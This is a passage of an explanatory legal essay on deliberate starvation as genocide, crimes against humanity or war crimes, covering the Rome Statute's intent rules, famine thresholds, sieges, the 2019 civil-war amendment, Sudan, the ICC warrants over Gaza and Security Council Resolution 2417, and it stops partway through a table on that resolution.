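# Deliberate Starvation and Deprivation of Subsistence as International Crimes

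## What counts as starvation in law, and how an international crime is put together

International criminal law allows courts to punish individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Deliberate starvation can amount to any of the first three. A commander who starves a besieged town may commit a war crime, and an official who cuts part of a population off from food and medicine may commit the crime against humanity of extermination, even in peacetime. The central text is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague.

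Lawyers have worked out when depriving people of the means to live is an international crime mostly by looking at sieges and famines in which the people in charge wanted to take territory, force obedience or get rid of the victims. The law is much less clear about a government that wishes its victims no harm but, over decades, moves food, water, land and energy away from them because others would get more welfare from the same resources. Those others could be people or, hypothetically, AI systems. Whether the officials responsible would be criminals depends on the details of a few definitions.

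### Starving and being starved

*The Purposes of Starvation* (Conley and de Waal, 2019) distinguishes between starvation as an outcome and starvation as an act. As an outcome, starvation is going without food until death. A healthy adult takes about two months to die this way, and few people do, even in famines. They usually die of infectious diseases such as cholera, malaria or measles, which spread among hungry people who have crowded together without clean water. As an act, starvation is one party blocking another's access to the means of staying alive. This includes burning a grain store or keeping people from their fields, their jobs, the market or the places where they forage.

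The law criminalizes depriving people of what they need to survive. If it required proof that victims died of hunger, it would be nearly useless, because a defendant could point to death certificates that list cholera as the cause.

The act also covers more than food. Akande and Gillard (2019), in *Conflict-induced food insecurity and the war crime of starvation of civilians*, argue that in the laws of war "starvation" extends to anything essential to survival in the circumstances, which in a cold winter could mean heating oil and blankets. They note that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, protects "objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population", and that its article on relief lists clothing, bedding and shelter among the supplies essential to survival. They also point to the negotiations over the Elements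 of Crimes, the document that breaks each ICC crime into its parts. A draft footnote explained that an intention to starve includes depriving people of anything they need to live, but the delegates dropped it because they thought it redundant.

### Hunger, acute malnutrition and famine

Aid agencies use different terms from the law, and their thresholds are easy to mistake for legal ones. They measure hunger as acute food insecurity, which the Tufts Famine Hackathon's *Hackathon Glossary* ties to how far households can meet basic survival needs at a given moment, whatever the cause. Acute malnutrition is a condition of a person's body, while famine is a condition of a whole area. In a child, acute malnutrition shows as wasting, which UN News' *What is famine?* describes as being "too thin for their height".

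The standard yardstick is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations use to grade food crises from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). The IPC (2024) classifies an area as in famine when all of the following hold:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
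- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day, from outright starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a city of half a million, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) puts the phase just below, "emergency", at 15 to 30% acute malnutrition and between one and two deaths per 10,000 people a day. A household can be in phase 5, which the IPC calls "catastrophe" when it applies to households, even if the surrounding area is not in famine. The IPC only classifies conditions; governments or international agencies declare a famine publicly.

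None of this is part of the definition of any crime. The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) does not mention famine or set a death rate at which starvation becomes criminal. That seems right, because the thresholds can fail to capture mass starvation. Conley and de Waal give the example of South Sudan between 2014 and 2018. Only two counties reached phase 5, for a few months, and several thousand people died there. But almost half the country spent two years or more in phases 3 and 4, and the best estimate for the whole period is 380,000 excess deaths, about half of them from hunger and related causes. Conley and de Waal conclude that widespread and protracted phase 4 conditions are grave enough for criminal responsibility. No court has adopted this proposal, but the South Sudan figures strongly support it.

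The death threshold is especially hard to apply. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey point out in *Rethinking current famine classification* that Gaza's normal death rate before October 2023 was below 0.1 per 10,000 people a day, so non-trauma deaths had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine line. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough. Deaths also lag behind food shortages. In the occupied western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before mortality rose. Data are also scarcest where the fighting is worst. In October 2026 the IPC reported child malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in South Darfur, both above the famine threshold, but its review committee still had too little survey data for a full analysis, according to UN News' *Sudan*.

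Michael Fakhri, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to food, goes much further. In *Starvation and the right to food* (2024), he treats the first reported death from malnutrition or dehydration as the surest sign of a starvation campaign, because he considers such deaths always preventable. The first death is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove a crime, since a court can infer very little from one death about who caused it or what that person knew.

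Famine reports are still evidence of knowledge at a trial, because an official who has read one can no longer claim to be unaware of what is happening.

### Context, act and mental element

A prosecutor has to prove an act, such as cutting off a town's food, and a mental element, meaning what the accused intended or knew. The prosecutor usually also has to prove a context that makes the act an international crime rather than an ordinary one. For a war crime, the context is an armed conflict. For a crime against humanity, it is a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". The Statute distinguishes genocide mainly by a further intention to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.

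ICC judges must acquit if the required context is missing, however many people died and however clearly the accused intended their deaths. Under article 22, judges must construe the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. They may not extend a definition by analogy to conduct that seems just as bad.

The general rule on the mental element is article 30. "Unless otherwise provided", a person is criminally responsible only if "the material elements are committed with intent and knowledge". The article then defines both words:

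- A person has intent as to conduct if he or she "means to engage in the conduct".
- A person has intent as to a consequence if he or she "means to cause that consequence" or, failing that, "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- Knowledge is awareness "that a circumstance exists", or awareness that a consequence, again, "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The second definition matters most in starvation cases. Suppose an official closes the only water main into a district, and forty residents die. If she closed it so that residents would die, she had direct intent. If she wanted the water for a factory and had nothing against the residents, but knew that they had no other supply and that some of them would die, she had oblique intent. If she thought tanker lorries would probably arrive, but knew there was a serious risk that they wouldn't and closed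 the main anyway, she was reckless. Her motive, the reason she wanted the water, is a separate matter. If she had wanted it for a hospital, her motive would be more sympathetic, but what she knew about the residents would be the same.

Direct and oblique intent both satisfy article 30. Motive is irrelevant unless the definition of a particular crime includes it. Article 31 lists grounds that excuse the accused, including mental disease, self-defence and duress, but a larger benefit to somebody else is not among them.

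Lawyers have disagreed about recklessness. Many continental legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing that a result may follow and accepting it. According to *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009), an ICC pre-trial chamber held in January 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that article 30 includes *dolus eventualis*. The same chamber declined to rely on the concept in September 2008, in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, and a different chamber rejected it in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. Badar reports that the German scholar Kai Ambos objected that the Bemba chamber had picked only one version of the concept, and that stricter versions, which require awareness or certainty of the result, might fit the article.

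The wording favours the narrower reading because it refers to a result that "will" occur, rather than one that may. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, states in its commentary that article 30 does not include recklessness. In its 2014 ruling on Lubanga's conviction, the ICC's Appeals Chamber required virtual certainty. The reckless official at the water main would therefore probably escape conviction at the ICC for the forty deaths.

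Her defence would be harder if she kept the main closed. Starving a population takes months and often years, and Conley and de Waal stress that the people in power find out, as they did even under censorship in Mao's China. An official who at first only ran a risk will sooner or later hear that the lorries never came. If she still leaves the valve shut, she knows what will follow, and her recklessness has become oblique intent. This is probably the most useful feature of article 30 for prosecuting starvation, but the prosecutor must still prove causation. Conley and de Waal write that the defence will blame poverty, weak hospitals, drought or an economic crisis instead.

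Fakhri argues that mass starvation is always intentional, through acts or omissions, and that every instance is therefore genocide or extermination. This is arguable as a claim about political responsibility, but it can't be right as a statement of criminal law, because article 30 requires a prosecutor to prove what the individual accused meant or knew.

### Courts, sources of law and the right to food

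Several kinds of court can try these crimes. The ICC tries only individuals, and heads of state have no immunity before it. It can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the accused is a national of such a state, although the UN Security Council can refer other situations to the prosecutor. It must leave a case to national courts unless they are unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely, and the preamble to the Rome Statute treats prosecution as the duty of every state. Before the ICC there were temporary tribunals, most notably those the Security Council set up in the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Their statutes lacked the detailed general provisions of the Rome Statute, as the American University Washington College of Law notes, and their judges had to work out much of the law themselves. Judges at the Yugoslavia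 tribunal accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for murder, according to the Case Matrix Network.

The same conduct can therefore be criminal in one court and not in another. The Rome Statute is a treaty, and its definitions govern the ICC. Customary international law exists alongside it and binds states because they follow its rules and accept them as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Articles 10 and 22 of the Statute preserve whatever is criminal under international law independently of the Statute, so a national court that applies custom may be able to convict a defendant whom the ICC would have to acquit.

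Not everything that international law forbids is a crime. Akande and Gillard write that, under the laws of war, a war crime can be narrower than the rule it is based on, but never broader. An army may therefore break the rule without any soldier or minister having committed the crime.

The gap is wider still with the right to food, which belongs to human rights law and binds states. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the 1966 treaty that contains the right, governments must realise it progressively, to the maximum of their available resources. Fakhri describes its core as freedom from hunger and starvation, and Akande and Gillard note that human rights law matters particularly where there is no armed conflict for the laws of war to govern. But the state is responsible for a breach, and the breach alone does not make any individual criminally liable.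 A government that lets its irrigation system decay, or spends its grain budget on something else, may violate the right to food of millions of people without any official committing an international crime.

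## Starving civilians as a method of warfare

For most of history, an army could lawfully starve a city into surrender. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, allowed commanders to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", if this would end the fighting sooner. When the defenders of a besieged town sent civilians out to save food, the besieger could drive them back in to make the food run out faster.

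In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg still held that a commander could lawfully cut off a besieged place from every outside source of sustenance. They were trying senior German officers in the High Command case. One defendant, Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, had commanded the army group that encircled Leningrad in September 1941. The siege lasted until January 1944, long after Leeb had given up his command, and historians usually put the civilian dead at 800,000 or more, most of them from hunger. The prosecutors accused Leeb over an order to fire artillery at civilians who tried to leave through the German lines. The judges found no crime in the order and cited the old rule that allowed besiegers to drive civilians back. They wrote that they "might wish the law were otherwise" but had to apply it as they found it.

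The rule made military sense because a garrison and the residents eat from the same stocks, so every civilian who stays inside hastens surrender. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 softened the rule only slightly. It required armies to let through medical supplies for civilians and essential food for children under fifteen, pregnant women and new mothers, but an army could refuse if it had serious reason to fear that the enemy would benefit.

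### The change in 1977

States reversed the rule in the two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Article 54 of Protocol I, on international armed conflicts, begins: "Starvation of civilians as a method of warfare is prohibited." Its second paragraph protects objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population, such as food, farmland, crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works. An army may not attack, destroy, remove or disable them for the specific purpose of denying their sustenance value to the civilian population or to the enemy. This applies whatever the army's motive, whether it wants to starve civilians out, make them move away or achieve something else.

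An army may, however, destroy food that feeds only enemy soldiers. It may also attack an object that supports the enemy's military action in some other way, such as an irrigation ditch that troops are using as a trench. But it may not do so if it can expect to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to leave. A state defending its own territory against invasion may also use scorched-earth tactics on land it still controls, if imperative military necessity requires it.

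So it is still lawful to starve soldiers. The difficulty is that a besieger can rarely starve them separately.

Article 14 of Protocol II is a shorter ban for civil wars, with a similar list of objects and none of these exceptions. Protocol II applies only where a government is fighting armed groups that control part of its territory, and many states with civil wars never joined it. Customary law fills much of this gap. Amnesty International's *Calling on States Parties to adopt the proposed amendment to Article 8(2)(e)* cites four rules in the customary law database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They prohibit starvation as a method of warfare and oblige the parties to allow humanitarian aid, and they apply in both international and civil wars, whichever treaties the state has ratified.

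Neither Protocol explicitly made starvation an international crime. Protocol I lists "grave breaches", which states must prosecute, but starving civilians is not among them. Dannenbaum notes in *Siege Starvation* that the first treaty to codify the crime was the Rome Statute in 1998.

### The war crime, element by element

Article 8(2)(b)(xxv) of the Statute defines the crime as "intentionally using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare". The perpetrator does this by cutting civilians off from indispensable objects, and one way to do so is "wilfully impeding relief supplies as provided for under the Geneva Conventions". The Elements of Crimes divide it into four parts:

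1. The perpetrator deprived civilians of objects indispensable to their survival.
2. The perpetrator intended to starve civilians as a method of warfare.
3. The conduct took place in the context of an international armed conflict and had a connection with it.
4. The perpetrator knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

How the deprivation comes about matters little for the first element. Soldiers can meet it by burning a granary, poisoning a well or turning back a convoy. Because the definition refers to relief supplies, a commander can commit the crime without destroying anything, by holding lorries at a checkpoint until the town behind it runs out of flour.

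The second element is the one that lawyers argue about most, and it gets its own discussion below.

The third and fourth elements confine the crime to war. The third requires the deprivation to be connected to the fighting. If a ministry ended a food subsidy to balance its budget while the army was at war on a distant border, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that connection. The fourth is much easier to prove, because the accused needs to know only that armed forces are fighting each other, not how a lawyer would classify the fighting.

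Starving civilians as a method of warfare can be a crime even if nobody dies. Wilful killing, another war crime, requires that the perpetrator killed one or more people, but the elements of the starvation crime include no such requirement. They also don't require proof that anyone became malnourished, because the second element concerns what the perpetrator intended. Dannenbaum points out in Just Security's *Does the ICC Have Jurisdiction Over the Starvation War Crime in Sudan?* that "starvation" also has a transitive meaning, the deliberate denial of sustenance to others. A commander who seals off a town may therefore already have committed the crime even if a relief column arrives after three weeks and everyone recovers. Deaths remain important as evidence of how severe the deprivation was, and murder and extermination do require them.

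### Civil wars and the 2019 amendment

The 1998 text covered only wars between states, which are now much less common than other wars. Dannenbaum notes that it is peculiarly unclear why the drafters limited it this way. Switzerland proposed an amendment, which the Court's member states adopted on 6 December 2019 in ICC Assembly of States Parties' *ICC-ASP/18/Res.5*. The Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, prints the new article 8(2)(e)(xix) in full in *Statuut van Rome inzake het Internationaal Strafhof* (2020). The article repeats the older definition almost word for word, omitting only the closing reference to the Geneva Conventions.

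Ratification has been slow. The amendment first took effect on 14 October 2021, for New Zealand, according to the UN Treaty Series' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*. Spain ratified it on 17 October 2025, according to the *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) from Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. In July 2026, *Amendment to the Statute of the International Criminal Court*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, listed 25 parties, a fifth of the Court's 125 members at the time.

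The low number matters because, under article 121(5) of the Statute, the Court may not try the new crime when it is committed by the nationals, or on the territory, of a member state that has not accepted the amendment. Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute's Flawed Amendment Regime* (2019) concludes that a member that doesn't ratify remains free under the Court's criminal law to starve its own civilians. The governments most likely to do this in a civil war can choose not to ratify.

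Since April 2023, the Sudanese Armed Forces, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, have been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. Dannenbaum's article in Just Security describes how both sides looted food and blocked aid while 18 million people faced acute food insecurity. Al-Burhan openly declared that no humanitarian access would reach areas under the paramilitaries' control until he had won. He named Nyala and El Geneina in Darfur, as well as Madani and Khartoum outside the region.

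Sudan never joined the Court, but the UN Security Council referred "the situation in Darfur" to the prosecutor in 2005. That leaves three difficulties for a starvation charge:

- The referral is old. The prosecutor treats it as still in force, and in the case of Libya the Court approved a warrant for events five years after a referral because they belonged to the same conflict. But the two Sudanese forces were allies until 2023, so a defendant could argue that theirs is a new war.
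- The referral covers only Darfur. Starvation that takes place wholly in Khartoum or Madani would seem to be out of the Court's reach.
- The crime of starvation in a civil war did not exist in the Statute in 2005, and Sudan has never accepted the amendment.

Dannenbaum considers the last of these the most vexing. One argument for jurisdiction is that the Security Council refers situations, not lists of crimes. Dannenbaum also draws on the international lawyer Dapo Akande, who argued in relation to Syria that an amendment becomes part of the Statute as soon as it is adopted. Since the purpose of a referral is to create jurisdiction without the state's consent, it shouldn't matter which states have ratified the amendment. The argument against jurisdiction is that lawyers often describe a referral as putting a state in the position of a member, and a state that was a member in 2005 could have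 refused the 2019 amendment. Dannenbaum answers that an actual member can also withdraw, which Sudan cannot, so the comparison with a consenting member is a poor one.

The case for jurisdiction looks somewhat stronger because consent played no part in Sudan's situation, but it is still a risky basis for a trial that might last years. Dannenbaum thinks the uncertainty could deter the prosecutor, and he suggests charging extermination or other inhumane acts instead, since both were in the Statute from the beginning. The starvation crime also exists in customary law, so a national court with jurisdiction over foreign war crimes would not need to consider article 121(5).

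### Which objects are indispensable

The list of indispensable objects in Protocol I begins with "such as", so it is open-ended. The judges who issued the Gaza warrants in November 2024 included objects well beyond crops and wells. According to the ICC's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants* (2024), the public summary of their decisions, civilians went without indispensable objects "including food, water, and medicine and medical supplies, as well as fuel and electricity".

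It is a little unclear whether "as well as" puts fuel and electricity inside the category or next to it, but the judges' reasoning is clearer. They explained that the cuts to electricity and fuel severely affected the availability of water and the ability of hospitals to provide care. Where water comes from electric pumps and desalination plants, people who lose electricity soon lose water too.

Yousuf Syed Khan, who has worked on UN inquiries into Syria, South Sudan and Ethiopia, takes this reasoning much further in his June 2026 essay, *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare*. He argues that investigators should look at the whole set of systems through which civilians get what they need, which he divides into three layers. The first holds the necessities themselves, such as food, crops and livestock. The second is the physical infrastructure that makes them available,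 including power grids, water treatment, refrigerated storage and roads. The third is administrative and economic, and covers banks, salaries, telecommunications, supply contracts and permits for aid.

Russian forces besieged the Ukrainian port of Mariupol from February to May 2022 and destroyed all fifteen of the city's electricity inputs within a week. The water supply relied on electric pumps and the heating relied on hot water, so residents lost both in temperatures as low as -12°C. They burned furniture to cook, melted snow and drank water from their radiators. The loss of power also cut off their telephones, so they couldn't find out where anyone was still handing out food.

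In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, mainly the third layer failed. The federal government cut off banking, electricity and telecommunications on the day fighting began in November 2020. It reimposed the blanket shutdown after its troops left much of the region in mid-2021, froze accounts, stopped salaries and forced more than 600 bank branches to close. Some markets still had food, but people couldn't access their money to buy it. Aid agencies were present, but only 15% of the cash they needed entered the region.

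Gaza lost all three layers at the same time. The loss of electricity stopped desalination, cold storage and sewage treatment, and sewage then contaminated the remaining water. Residents could not leave for better-supplied places, and evacuation orders crowded them into areas where supplies were shrinking.

Khan's legal point is that courts may miss the crime if they take each measure alone. An official can defend the freezing of bank accounts on security grounds, and no single administrative act in Tigray might satisfy the elements. Over months, however, the measures together cut six million people off from food, medicine and the money to buy them. He proposes that investigators infer a guilty mind only when four conditions are all met:

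- The population's access to necessities depends on the component that the accused disabled.
- No realistic substitute is available at the scale required.
- Access falls below what people need to survive. As a benchmark for water, Khan gives 15 litres per person per day.
- The accused actually knew about the dependence and the lack of substitutes.

As an example of evidence for the last condition, he cites a 2008 Israeli government document, known as the "Red Lines" paper, which calculated how the food supply to Gaza related to its people's nutrition.

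One objection is that this would turn every long urban siege into a starvation crime, since all cities depend on connected infrastructure. Khan replies that he wants to reconstruct how civilians got their food, not propose a wider crime. His conditions do exclude many cases. Bombing a water treatment plant would not count as starvation if residents have other sources of water, though it may be unlawful for other reasons. He also excludes cases where hunger was only one foreseeable risk among several outcomes.

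The argument is convincing for power stations and pumps, where the causal chain is short and easy to explain. It is weaker for banks and payrolls. Khan concedes that the crime as drafted refers to objects, that a salary system isn't one, and that the question is unresolved. A good reply is that the first element requires that civilians lost indispensable objects, by whatever means. Freezing a family's bank account can deprive it of food as effectively as a roadblock. But judges must construe the definition strictly, and they would also need to identify a person who understood the combined effect. In a large government, the finance official, the telecoms regulator and the general at the checkpoint may each know only about their own part.

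### What a besieger has to intend

The most important open question about article 8(2)(b)(xxv) is whether a commander commits a war crime by sealing off a town to starve the fighters inside it, knowing that the residents will go hungry too. No international court has given a judgment on the crime. Khan finds only one completed national case, which a court in Zadar, Croatia, decided in 1997, and a trial of five men in Koblenz, Germany, that was still going on in June 2026.

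Dannenbaum describes the two main positions on the mental state the crime requires. On the narrower view, the prosecutor must prove that the besieger meant to use civilians' suffering as a weapon. On the wider view, the prosecutor need only prove that the besieger cut off supplies knowing that civilians would starve.

Supporters of the narrower view can rely on the wording. Under Article 30, knowledge of a result can count as intent "unless otherwise provided". The second element refers to a perpetrator who "intended to starve civilians as a method of warfare", which can be read as providing otherwise. Supporters also appeal to military necessity. A siege spares the attacker a bloody street assault, and some lawyers argue that it can't work unless it seals off everyone inside. A further argument is that starvation, unlike a bomb, takes weeks to kill, and throughout that time somebody can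 still prevent the deaths, for example by surrendering. Dannenbaum thinks this slowness makes starvation worse, and compares it to torture.

His own reading, which he sets out most concisely in Just Security, has two routes to a conviction. The main one starts from the settled rule that a mostly civilian population remains civilian even if there are fighters among it. Starving a population means deliberately denying it sustenance, so a besieger who blocks food in order to deny sustenance to everyone in a town is intentionally starving civilians. His motive may be to put pressure on the garrison, but that does not change what he intended. The second route applies when the besieger wasn't trying to deny anyone sustenance but knew that starvation was virtually certain to follow.

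An example illustrates the difference. A colonel is besieging a town with 50,000 residents and 3,000 fighters, and all the town's food arrives by one road, over a bridge.

| What the colonel does | If a purpose to starve civilians is necessary | On Dannenbaum's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all food so that desperate residents will force the fighters to give up | Crime | Crime |
| Blocks all food to weaken the fighters, knowing that residents rely on the same supply | No crime | Crime |
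| Blows up the bridge to stop ammunition, knowing that no food can then get in | No crime | Crime, because he knows the result |
| Blows up the bridge to stop ammunition, believing that aid will probably arrive by air | No crime | No crime |

In a typical siege, the commander wants to weaken the enemy fighters. If the law requires a purpose to starve civilians, he can say that he regretted their hunger and only wanted the fighters to run short of supplies. Almost any besieger could say this, and it would be very hard to disprove without a recorded order or an incautious speech, so the ban would mainly catch commanders who openly declare that they mean to starve civilians.

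The colonel's excuse is also weaker than it looks, because armed men usually eat first. If 3,000 fighters control the food stores in a town of 53,000, a blockade will make them go hungry only after nearly everyone else has. A colonel who understands this can't easily claim that civilian hunger is a side effect, because his plan depends on it.

Article 54 gives Dannenbaum further support. It prohibits acts meant to deny food for its sustenance value to civilians or the enemy, whatever the motive. It makes an exception for food that feeds only soldiers, which implies that food for a mixed population is protected. The support is incomplete because this prohibition covers attacking, destroying, removing or disabling objects, and a colonel who merely closes a road can argue that he has done none of these. He would then face only the general ban on starvation as a method of warfare, which would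 leave the original dispute unresolved.

The destruction of the bridge is a harder case for the wider reading. Even if the colonel's knowledge counts as intent to starve, the prosecutor must still show that he used starvation "as a method of warfare". He wanted to stop ammunition, and hunger in the town contributed nothing to his plan. Khan reports that some read this phrase as requiring that starvation be used to gain a military advantage, while others regard any intentional starvation of civilians in war as a method of warfare.

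A court could reasonably convict a colonel who blocks food from entering a besieged area and acquit one who destroys a bridge. This would follow Dannenbaum's account of what it means to starve a civilian population, but it would not make every act of war that foreseeably leads to hunger a starvation crime. A besieging colonel could still lawfully keep out weapons, search lorries and let food through under supervision. Letting residents leave would also help his case, but those who stayed because they were old, ill or afraid would still be civilians.

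### The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant

On 21 November 2024, the three judges of the ICC's Pre-Trial Chamber I unanimously issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Prime Minister of Israel, and Yoav Gallant, its defence minister during the events in question. They were the Court's first warrants for the crime of starving civilians as a method of warfare. The warrants are secret to protect witnesses, but the ICC published a summary of the findings. The warrants cover the period from 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024, when the prosecutor applied for them. The judges applied the standard for an arrest, "reasonable grounds to believe", which is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction.

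The judges had to classify the war before they could apply the 1998 version of the crime. They held that the law of international armed conflict applied between Israel and Palestine, because both are parties to the Geneva Conventions and Israel occupies at least parts of Palestine. They classified the fighting between Israel and Hamas as a non-international conflict. Since the charges concerned what Israeli authorities did to the civilian population, the judges applied the law of international conflict and did not rely on the 2019 amendment.

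On starvation, they found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had "intentionally and knowingly" deprived the civilians of Gaza of what they needed to survive. They relied on the following points:

- The two men impeded humanitarian aid and failed to facilitate relief by all means available, which disrupted the supply of food and other essential goods.
- Decisions to allow more aid were often conditional. They were a response to international pressure or to requests from the United States, and their purpose was not to fulfil Israel's legal obligations or to supply the population adequately. The increases were in any case too small.
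- The judges could identify no clear military need, or other justification under the laws of war, for the restrictions on relief operations.
- The deprivation went on for a long time, despite warnings from the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General, governments and aid groups.
- Netanyahu had made a statement that connected the halt in essential goods with the goals of the war.

This list contains evidence for each reading of intent. The warnings and the length of time suggest knowledge, while the statement about the goals of the war suggests that deprivation was part of the plan. The judges did not have to choose between the readings, and the summary does not mention the dispute. They probably mentioned military need because the laws of war let an army inspect and control relief convoys, so they had to ask whether these restrictions were of that kind. The remark could instead mean that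 a real military need might have excused the restrictions, which would conflict with the view that the ban is absolute.

The judges also found reasonable grounds for three crimes against humanity, which they considered part of a widespread and systematic attack on Gaza's civilian population. The murder charge concerns civilians, including children, who died of malnutrition and dehydration. The charge of other inhumane acts concerns limits on medical supplies, especially anaesthetics and anaesthesia machines, which forced doctors to operate on wounded people and amputate limbs, including children's, without anaesthetic or with unsafe substitutes. On persecution, the judges considered that the same conduct deprived a significant part of the population of rights such as life and health, and that the two men targeted the population on political or national grounds.

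The judges also found that both men, as civilian superiors, bore responsibility for intentional attacks on civilians, a war crime unrelated to hunger, because they failed to prevent or repress the attacks or have them investigated. The prosecutor's material supported this finding for only two incidents.

The prosecutor also requested a charge of extermination, which the judges refused. They accepted that the lack of food, water, electricity, fuel and medical supplies had created conditions "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of the civilian population", wording very close to the definition of that crime, and that civilians had died as a result. But they could not determine from the material up to 20 May 2024 that all the elements of extermination were present. The summary doesn't identify the missing element. Because the refusal depends on the evidence for those seven months,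 a prosecutor could apply again with more evidence.

On the same day, the judges issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, the commander of Hamas's military wing, for crimes including murder, torture, rape and hostage-taking. They ended that case after Hamas confirmed his death in January 2025.

### Israel's objections and the state of the case

Israel denies that it has committed war crimes in Gaza. On the starvation charge, its officials have argued that they let in large amounts of aid and that Hamas stole much of it. At trial, this argument would address both the first and second elements, since someone who lets in food that others steal has not obviously deprived anyone or intended to. So far, the proceedings have been almost entirely about whether the Court may hear the case.

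Israel objects mainly that it never joined the Court. The judges answered in November 2024 that Israel's consent isn't necessary, because the Court has jurisdiction over crimes on the territory of Palestine, which joined in 2015. Critics reply that Palestine could not give the Court this power. JNS's *The court that forgot the law*, an opinion piece of November 2026, argues that joining a treaty can't turn an entity into a state. It adds that the Oslo Accords of the 1990s never gave the Palestinian Authority criminal jurisdiction over Israelis, so it had none to transfer to the Court. It also argues that a serving prime minister of a non-member has immunity and that Israel's own courts can deal with any crimes.

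*Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026), an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, gives a more detailed version of the first objection. Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser, both scholars at Tel Aviv University, argue that the Court never examined on the merits whether Palestine was a state in 2015, and that the Palestinian government had no authority in Gaza at the time. They nevertheless regard the American sanctions on the Court's judges and prosecutors as incompatible with judicial independence.

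Israel's appeals have partly succeeded. The Pre-Trial Chamber first dismissed Israel's challenge to jurisdiction as premature. In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber found that the Pre-Trial Chamber had erred in law by not properly addressing Israel's arguments, and sent the matter back, as JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel's jurisdictional challenge* reported. Israel then asked for the warrants to be dismissed while the challenge was pending. The judges refused in July 2025 and denied permission to appeal in October, according to The National (2025).

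Israel had also complained that the prosecutor should have sent it a new notice before investigating the war that began in October 2023. Such a notice gives a state the chance to say that it is investigating the matter itself. The Appeals Chamber rejected the complaint by three votes to two in December 2025, according to JURIST's *ICC appeals chamber affirms jurisdiction to investigate alleged war crimes in Gaza*. Ynet's *ICC rejects Israel appeal, arrest warrants for Netanyahu, Gallant remain in force* quotes the Israeli Foreign Ministry's objection that a "razor-thin majority" had denied a democratic state with independent courts its right to prior notification. Opinio Juris' *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel's Appeals* (2025) points out that to stop the case, Israel need only conduct genuine investigations of Netanyahu and Gallant for substantially the same conduct.

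In July 2026 the Court's member states removed Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had requested the warrants, by 82 votes out of 125, over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Israel demanded that the Court cancel the warrants, but only the judges can withdraw them, as Arnaout (2026) noted for the Turkish agency Anadolu. Israel has also asked the Court to disqualify Karim Khan from the case, and the judges had not ruled on that request when Keshkentii and Plesser wrote. In September 2026 a deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told CNN that the case was "still proceeding" and that her office had taken no steps to withdraw anything, according to Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026). Two Israeli challenges were then pending, one on jurisdiction.

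Political pressure on the Court has grown since. JNS reports that on 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials to the Court itself. In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who is wanted by the Court, signed a declaration in Shenzhen warning it against abusing its jurisdiction. IsraelInfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, an article marking two years since the warrants, reported that neither Netanyahu nor Gallant had been brought to The Hague. The Court does not hold trials without the accused, so the Koblenz judges may well rule on the starvation crime first.

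## Security Council Resolution 2417 on conflict and hunger

The UN Security Council can act while people are still going hungry, whereas criminal courts usually deal with starvation years later. The Council can order sanctions, send peacekeepers or refer a situation to the ICC, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto these steps. On 24 May 2018 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2417, on hunger in armed conflict. Its sponsors, Côte d'Ivoire, Kuwait, the Netherlands and Sweden, present it in the meeting record as the Council's first unequivocal condemnation of starvation as a method of warfare (UN Security Council, 2018).

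### What the thirteen paragraphs do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2417* (2018) consists of a preamble and thirteen numbered paragraphs, which lawyers call operative.

| Paragraphs | What the Council does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls on warring parties to spare civilians, farms, markets, mills, water systems and food transport | Repeats existing law |
| 2, 3 | Stresses that hunger and displacement feed each other, and that aid should suit people's sex and age | None of its own |
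| 4 | Calls for safe access for aid workers, invites reports of unlawful denial, and expresses willingness to take "appropriate steps" | Repeats existing law and states an intention |
| 5, 6 | Strongly condemns starvation as a method of warfare, unlawful denial of aid, and depriving civilians of indispensable objects | Condemnation |
| 7, 8 | Urges the parties to protect infrastructure that aid depends on, and their allies to remind them of the law | Exhortation |
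| 9 | Recalls that the Council can impose sanctions on people or organisations that obstruct aid | Repeats an existing power |
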